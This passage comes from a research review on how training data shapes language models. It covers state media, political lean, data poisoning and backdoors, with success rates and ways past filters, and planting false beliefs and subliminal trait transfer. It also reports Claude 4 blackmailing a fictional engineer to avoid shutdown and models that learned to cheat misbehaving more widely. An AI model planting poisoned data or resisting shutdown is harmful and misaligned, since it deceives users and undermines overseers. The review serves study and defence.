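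If commercial models have learned from the same material, they should be friendlier to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, translated into one language so that they could not tell which was which. On 70 questions about China, they found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure for the China questions was higher for the larger models (88.2% for Claude Opus and 84.0% for GPT-4o) than for the smaller ones (68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5). The same pattern appeared in the fifth study, which used 822 questions that users had asked ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

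These two studies show that the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese might think better of China. That may not be the whole explanation, because several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, while showing no clear preference about Britain or the United States. This pattern looks more like Chinese foreign policy than national pride.

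The sixth study covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. Where the press was most free, there was little difference, or answers in the national language were slightly less favourable. Questions about the United States and China did not show the same trend, so the models were not simply more positive in some languages. The finding is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways.

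Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size in commercial models is unknown because nobody has trained one with and without the state's text. Direct control may well matter more, since DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. Most of the audits used models from 2023 to 2025, but the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with the newest models available at publication and found similar results.

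### Small languages and large ones

A government's influence on a model should be greater in languages that few others publish in. In October 2026, Li and colleagues released a dataset that shows where this is the case. It contains 118 million state media articles, from 136 countries and in 114 languages, extracted from the public training datasets FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They count as state media any outlet that a government owns, funds or heavily influences, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. They label each outlet by whether the government controls its content, using judgments from the State Media Monitor database.

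| Language | State media's share of web pages | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

By these figures, controlled outlets supply about a tenth of all Uyghur web text. Whether this changes how models answer in Uyghur is an open question, because Waight and colleagues did not test that language.

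In larger languages, other pages dilute the state's output. State media makes up 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% from CulturaX, but Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of those matches came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The datasets and definitions differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting only pages on the outlets' own websites misses most copies of their text.

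In English, controlled outlets rose from 39% of state media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025, largely because independent outlets' pages became scarce. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent jump in the controlled share mainly to independent publishers starting to block web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Controlled outlets can also reach users when a chatbot cites them in a live answer, regardless of what the model learned in training.

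### Left and right

Training text can also lean one way without a government directing it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of the mostly English text used to train three open models. An average of 5% to 6% of the pretraining documents took a political side, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two post-training datasets, both from the model OLMo 3, left-leaning documents were 4.5 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, though fewer documents were political.

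They then compared the data with the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training, which suggests the lean did not begin with human raters.

But there are only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets resemble one another so closely (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably also match data it wasn't trained on. The correlation therefore cannot show which text shaped the model's opinions. Ceron and colleagues call their result associative rather than causal.

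### Who decides what counts as propaganda

A developer can remove suspect text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the Russian text for its 30-billion-parameter model of 34 European languages. The team first dropped blacklisted websites, including outlets banned under EU law and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. Software then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics, and the team deleted those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

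Their justification is that Russian law makes the available text unrepresentative. People who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine risk up to 15 years in prison, so Russian web pages on the subject show what people can safely publish rather than the range of what they think. This is a strong argument against basing a model's answers on how often each view appears in the text.

However, the method is crude because deleting whole topics removes an exile's article against the war along with the government's articles supporting it. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They have not yet tested the model for political bias, so there is no evidence yet on whether the filter changed its answers.

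They present the website bans as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice, but they chose the topics themselves. Other researchers use different criteria. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people use it to discredit media they oppose, and instead classify articles by whether the state scripted or selected them. Li and colleagues classify outlets by who controls them, so their results depend on the labels in a single database, State Media Monitor. In 2025 the database changed its label for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This means 58% of the English pages from US state media now count as controlled, including pages from years when the agency was labelled independent. Under the 2024 labels, none would. The English figure still rises with the 2022 labels, but from 33% to 82% rather than from 39% to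 93%.

None of these criteria depends on whether a claim is true. A scripted article can be accurate, and Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the models' answers were, not whether they were true. Outsiders can at least check authorship and control. Ceron and colleagues doubt that political neutrality is possible and ask developers to document what is in their data instead. TildeOpen does this better than most commercial models, because people who disagree with its filter can see what it removed and why.

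### What models learn about AI from text about AI

Science fiction, news and safety research often describe AI systems that lie or seize power. A chatbot writes in the role of an AI assistant, so these descriptions could affect how it behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested for this possible effect, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, in *Alignment Pretraining*. Misalignment here means acting against what developers and users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

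Researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One learned from ordinary web text and one from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other. Each version then chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, in 4,174 short scenarios.

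| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples clearly help, even in scenarios that the documents did not cover. The evidence for harm is weaker. Random guessing would score 50%, so a score of 45% or 51% may partly reflect a small model with no firm tendency either way. Extra text about bad conduct made no difference in scenarios it did not cover. The best evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm is that the model improved when Tice and colleagues removed it.

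They then gave all four versions the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on examples of good conduct chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The version trained on added examples of bad conduct also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can correct a behaviour more easily once the model has learned to represent it. But when they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted. They trained each version only once, and tested it on choices between two written options, which are much simpler than acting as an agent.

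*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides evidence from a commercial model. In earlier tests by its developer, Anthropic, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model's safety training, mostly chats, had not covered such situations, so it relied on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, probably including science fiction. In one similar test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

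To change those expectations, the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This shows that good stories help, but showing that bad stories caused the blackmail would require training a model without them. A small set of chats in which the assistant advised users on ethical dilemmas was more effective than the stories, cutting misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

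Text can also change how a model generalises from bad behaviour it has learned. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that had learned to cheat on tasks also began to misbehave more widely. When pretraining-style documents broke the association between cheating and being bad in general, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI did not prevent a similar spread of misbehaviour, so the specific content of the text seems to matter.

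Later training can easily override such text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about fictional shipping dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) instead favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it endorsed the charter about as much as before. By the behavioural standard, it no longer believed in the charter, because it usually did not act on what it asserted.

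Two of the charter's seven rules never came up in the practice examples. Even when all the examples favoured the charter, the model followed these two rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about it. The tasks were artificial and the post-training was lighter than a commercial developer's, but the results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct their documents described. In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the 164 examples rewarded the opposite conduct.

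## Planting claims in training data on purpose

State media reaches training data because governments publish so much of it. An attacker with far fewer pages can try data poisoning, which means writing text to change a model and putting it where developers will collect it. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a secret phrase. Getting a model to state a false claim as true is a different task, because the claim usually has to compete with what honest writers have published on the subject.

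### What an attacker needs

An attacker may want a model to state a falsehood, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, or to prefer one brand of printer to another. Either change affects everyone who asks about the subject. Other attackers want a backdoor, which is a behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger is often a string of characters that nobody would type by accident. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor.

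To plant a claim or a preference, an attacker only has to get text into the training data, since users will ask the relevant questions anyway. A backdoor also requires someone to put the trigger into the model's context later. Attackers can type it themselves or place it on a web page that the model may retrieve. For example, a publisher could plant text that makes models fail when they process a certain string, then add that string to its own pages to stop chatbots from using them.

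Pretraining data is the easier target, because most of it comes from web pages that anyone can write or edit. Developers check post-training data more carefully, and an attacker might have to infiltrate a contractor that supplies it.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Most early research on poisoning studied the effects of changing a dataset and assumed that an attacker could do so. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

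Carlini and colleagues' other method exploits the schedule of Wikipedia's snapshots. Developers train on these copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes on fixed dates by working through the articles in order. An edit made just before the software copies an article stays in that snapshot permanently, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. From records of past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

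Zhang, Rando and colleagues then tested what such access could achieve (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024). They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and gave them ordinary post-training. Backdoors that made the model produce gibberish or repeat its prompt survived post-training, as did false claims and product preferences planted without a trigger, but a backdoor for obtaining harmful answers did not. The gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

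These figures are shares of the dataset, and a fixed share becomes harder to reach as datasets grow. In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens. If attackers needed a fixed share, the largest models would be the safest.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a simple backdoor takes about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the size of the model or its training set. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with larger models getting more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination of model size, training set size and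 number of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger to see whether it had learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty, −log p, so a text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was visibly gibberish.

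At every model size, the rise was over 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was therefore more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, with no clear loss of effect. The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

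Two smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

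The figure of 250 comes from tests with this trigger and these long documents, so other attacks may need more or fewer. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting any documents into a training set, rather than the number needed.

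### From a comment box to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that difficulty for the comment sections of ordinary websites. A planted comment reaches the training data only if the page accepts comments, the developer's software extracts the comment along with the rest of the page, and the page then passes the developer's filters. The chance of success for a page picked at random is the product of three probabilities:

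P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page passes filters)

For the first of these, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the existing comments in stored copies of pages with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the extraction software used for several open training sets. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

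They then applied the filters for Dolma 3, the dataset behind the OLMo 3 models. Simple rules about length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8% of the pages. The language filter passed 40.4% of what was left, and a program that scores the quality of writing passed 47.1% of the remainder. Together the filters let through 5.5%, so the full calculation is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

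An attacker has to try about n/0.0013 pages to place n documents, or roughly 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

This figure includes pages without comment sections, which make up about 97% of the total and which an attacker could skip. An attacker who posted only on pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 comments for 250 successes (250/(0.719 × 0.055)). The attack is harder than this formula implies, because in a larger sample of pages with comment sections, only 23% let people post without an account. Moderators and spam filters would also delete some comments before a crawler arrived, and an analysis of stored pages cannot measure how many.

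The target of 250 comments is also uncertain, because it comes from documents averaging 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about a thirtieth as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments can create a backdoor. If the amount of text matters rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments and would have to try more than 6 million random pages.

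Graf and colleagues also checked whether attackers could plant text through advertisements, which anyone can buy. They examined more than a million advertising slots and found no advertisers' text in the stored pages. Most advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's software does not run them.

### What the planted comments did

Graf and colleagues next trained models on comments that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The five models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of their training tokens. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained on clean text did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table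 shows the increase over those models in percentage points, before and after post-training on clean conversations.

| Model size | 0.001% poisoned | 0.01% poisoned | 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
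| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

Pretraining alone produced a clear bias at every model size, but post-training removed more of it in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the added bias after post-training, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. The larger models were also trained on more poisoned text, because their training sets were larger and the poisoned percentage was the same. Their remaining bias is hard to distinguish from noise, since the test used only 20 held-out items for each pair of companies.

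The planted comments in the table imitated a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Versions without any labels worked about as well before post-training but had no measurable effect on the two largest models afterwards.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their models were trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, about twice as many as the most heavily poisoned model in the later study, and the two studies also used different claims and different post-training. It is therefore too early to conclude that large models lose planted preferences.

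### Why a belief may need more documents than a backdoor

Suppose that a training set contains n planted texts that answer a question one way and m honest texts that answer it another way. A model that matches frequencies will give the planted answer a probability of

n / (n + m)

A trigger appears only in the attacker's documents, so the planted share of the text about it is 100% however large the training set becomes. The model still has to see enough examples to learn the pattern, but additional clean text contains no evidence against it.

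By contrast, the number of pages needed to plant a claim about the Nile grows with the number of genuine pages on the subject. If 1,000 genuine pages compare the two rivers, 250 planted pages make up 20% of the total. In a training set 20 times as large, with 20,000 genuine pages on the subject, the same 250 make up 1.2%. The attacker would need 5,000 to get back to 20%, and more than 20,000 to change the output of a model that always picks the more probable answer.

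By this argument, beliefs about obscure subjects should behave like backdoors. Nobody had written about bixonimania before its inventors did, so no other text competed with their few pages. The same would apply to a minor company, or to a well-known subject in a language with few web pages.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 59% of the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones got 49%, about their share of the training text. With 60% false text, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of cases, and with 80% it did so in 90%. It may therefore be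 that scattered mistakes partly cancel out, while a coordinated falsehood gets weight in proportion to how often it appears.

Something similar happens with facts outside mathematics. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-2 XL, gave two conflicting answers probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41 after training on both. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained finished models on mixtures of true and false statements about 52 subjects. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% of the time when half were, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more were. But every run had the same length, so a higher share of false statements also meant a larger number of them, and the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered.

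Some evidence points the other way. Graf and colleagues report poison rates, but multiplying each rate by the size of the training set gives the number of poisoned tokens. This makes it possible to compare small and large models that read similar amounts of planted text:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million: +9.5 | 709 million: +11.1 |
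| About 560,000 | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

In each row, the larger model was trained on about ten times as much clean text for every poisoned token. In three of the four rows, the bias before post-training was nearly the same, as one would expect if the effect depended on the number of planted texts rather than their share. One possible reason is that few web pages compare Citroën with Renault for rural driving, so there was little other text to counter the comments. Another is that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

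Adding clean examples to fine-tuning data can strengthen a trait taught by poisoned examples instead of diluting it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which this happened with a fixed number of poisoned examples, but only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. Adding general instructions did not strengthen the trait.

Experiments suggest that 250 documents are often too few to make a model believe a claim. In one test described in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters believed 8% of false facts after training on one document about each, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that models usually came to believe a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that implausible facts needed more. Both studies trained finished models, which may already have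 learned the truth, and neither result shows how the number of documents needed changes as honest text is added.

A third outcome is general damage to the quality of a model's writing, which researchers have described in terms of the poisoned share of the training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones and found that the relative rise in perplexity on ordinary text was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to each model at a given stage of training. For a given model, halving the share therefore reduces the damage by a predictable factor. A few hundred documents could give a large model a backdoor while leaving its general quality almost unchanged, which is another reason ordinary tests would miss it.

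### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share, researchers would have to vary the numbers of planted and honest documents independently. They could invent 80 harmless facts, for instance about fictional towns, and write two conflicting accounts of each. One account would stand in for the honest text and the other for the planted claim. Each account could appear in 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents, which gives 16 combinations with five facts in each. All 80 facts could go into the same pretraining run, so researchers could test every combination with one model.

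The researchers would then repeat the run with several model sizes and, at each size, with different amounts of unrelated text. If only the number of planted documents matters, belief will rise with n in the same way at every value of m. If their share matters, belief will be similar for facts with the same n/(n + m). If adding unrelated text lowers belief even when n and m stay the same, neither account is complete. Including a simple backdoor in every run would show whether the result of Souly and colleagues holds for these models.

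Tests of whether a model has acquired a planted belief should go beyond direct questions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, and the models then preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. The researchers also used each model's yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards. This procedure picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on matching true statements. By the behavioural standard, a model that gives the planted answer but seldom acts on it has only partly acquired the belief.

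The same study shows why comparison models matter. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on Facebook posts which said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 for a model trained on corrected posts and 1 for a model trained on neutral text. Without the corrected posts, it would be unclear whether the false wording caused the answers or whether any text about arson would have.

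All the models in the proposed experiment should also go through realistic post-training, since Graf and colleagues found that it can remove most of a planted preference.

### Defences

Developers can stop some attacks before training by checking where a file came from. Carlini and colleagues propose that datasets include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does, to protect against expired domains. The method is reliable but discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Most of the others had changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues also suggest taking snapshots of Wikipedia pages in a random order, or delaying the snapshots until volunteers have had time to undo bad edits. None of these measures helps against a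 page that was misleading from the start.

Quality filters reduce the number of planted comments, but mostly by rejecting pages with comment sections for unrelated reasons. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters do not check facts, and one comment that passed said that gravity does not exist in Australia.

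Software that looks for unusual examples often misses poisoned ones written in ordinary sentences. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several such detectors on 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 normal ones. Most detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

Deduplication works against an attacker who pastes the same page everywhere, but it had no effect on the planted comments. The software compared whole documents, and each comment was only a small part of an otherwise unique page. Comparing shorter passages would catch exact copies, though an attacker could use a language model to write thousands of variations.

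Provenance, meaning who wrote a text and when, may be more useful. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers separate comments from the main text and either drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also compare two snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. But dropping or filtering comments and forum posts can discard information that people have not written down elsewhere. These methods also cannot identify false claims that a website's owner publishes openly.

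Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this step. They took pages that had already passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish planted after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents. In a backdoor for harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents and the harmful content in 70%. False or one-sided claims in ordinary prose survived in 65.3%.

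If a developer rewrites every page, these rates mean that an attacker would have to try about 290,000 random pages, instead of 190,000, to place 250 copies of a claim. Placing 250 gibberish documents would take about 16 million. Rewriting therefore defends well against backdoors that need few documents, but poorly against false claims. The best protection against false claims may be accurate text on the same subjects, and a developer can add more of it where reliable pages are scarce.

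Developers can also check the finished model. Anthropic points out that the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. Standard benchmarks can miss the poisoning, however. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a study by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests did not change. Comparing the model's answers with a database of medical facts caught 92% of the harmful ones, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. This method works only in fields that have a maintained database of facts.

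Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data, at several rates, and see which survive to the end of training. Harmless invented facts could serve the same purpose. Few outside researchers can afford to pretrain a model of commercial size, so tests by developers may be the most practical way to learn whether results from models with 1 billion or 13 billion parameters apply to the models people use.

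## How firmly implanted beliefs hold and how traits pass between models

A model that states a planted claim may still drop it as soon as a user objects, or ignore it in a task where it matters. To test how firmly such beliefs hold, researchers have implanted false facts in models, then argued with the models and examined their internal activity. Other researchers have found that one model can pick up another's preferences from lists of numbers that seem unrelated to those preferences.

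### Documents that take a falsehood for granted

The usual way to implant a belief is synthetic document finetuning. Suppose researchers want a fully trained model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They have another model write thousands of textbook passages, news articles and papers that treat 450°F as common knowledge. Then they train the first model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

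In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues built on an earlier version of this method by Wang and colleagues (2025). They began with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, including its causes and consequences. A model used this description to plan, write and revise the documents. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each starting with a special tag, and on 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tags and web pages, the model mentioned the implanted fact too often when answering unrelated questions. Training on many paraphrases of the original description, rather than on varied documents, produced a belief that the model applied less widely.

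Slocum and colleagues compared this method with putting the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 prompts, and with editing selected weights directly. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and tested each belief in three ways.

The first test was whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Both the documents and the prompt usually changed the answers, but direct editing did not reliably change them.

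The second test was whether the belief survived a challenge. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Beliefs given in the prompt often collapsed, while most beliefs trained in through documents held, and the model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning did not dislodge the beliefs either. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on the cake documents noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

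The third test used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from the numbers the model computes while processing it. Slocum and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary true and false statements, and it usually classified implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, and the model gave those up under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a firm belief.

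They therefore built a harder test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and included in the test another 20 true facts that the model had already learned. They then trained probes specifically to separate the false facts from the true ones, training each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and testing it on the remaining one.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Held under challenge | Found by the stricter probe |
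|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Not reliably | Yes |

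The results for recent events are weaker evidence than they look, because no training text contradicted those claims and the original model already favoured many of them. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false claim that the event never happened seemed more likely. The claims about golf and concrete are better evidence, because the documents had to overcome what the model had already learned. A positive result from the stricter probe does not prove disbelief, though, because the probe may have detected words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than on normal web pages.

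The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By the behavioural standard, this is at most a partial belief, although someone who asked only physics questions would have concluded that the belief was complete.

A belief seems to hold more firmly when it is in the model's weights than when it is in the context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes models trained to adopt whatever facts appear in a tagged part of their instructions. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but in long arguments the models still gave up those beliefs more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

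Political opinions spread less evenly to other subjects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted most on direct political questions and less on questions about their broader worldview, though the training also affected their results on a task that measured gender bias. Training on synthetic documents can also shape what a model learns afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received the same alignment training but ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

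### A preference hidden in numbers

All these methods use text that a person could read and object to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from text that does not mention it, an effect they called subliminal learning (published in *Nature* in 2026). It appears in distillation, a common way to make a cheaper model by training a "student" to imitate the outputs of a "teacher".

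In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. The student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies. As a control, a second student trains on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. Researchers then ask both students about their favourite animal.

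In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that had a preference for cats. That teacher's student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for the comparison student.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect for animals and extended it to people. In their tests of Qwen on politicians, the comparison student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78%. It also became less likely to refuse to name a favourite politician at all.

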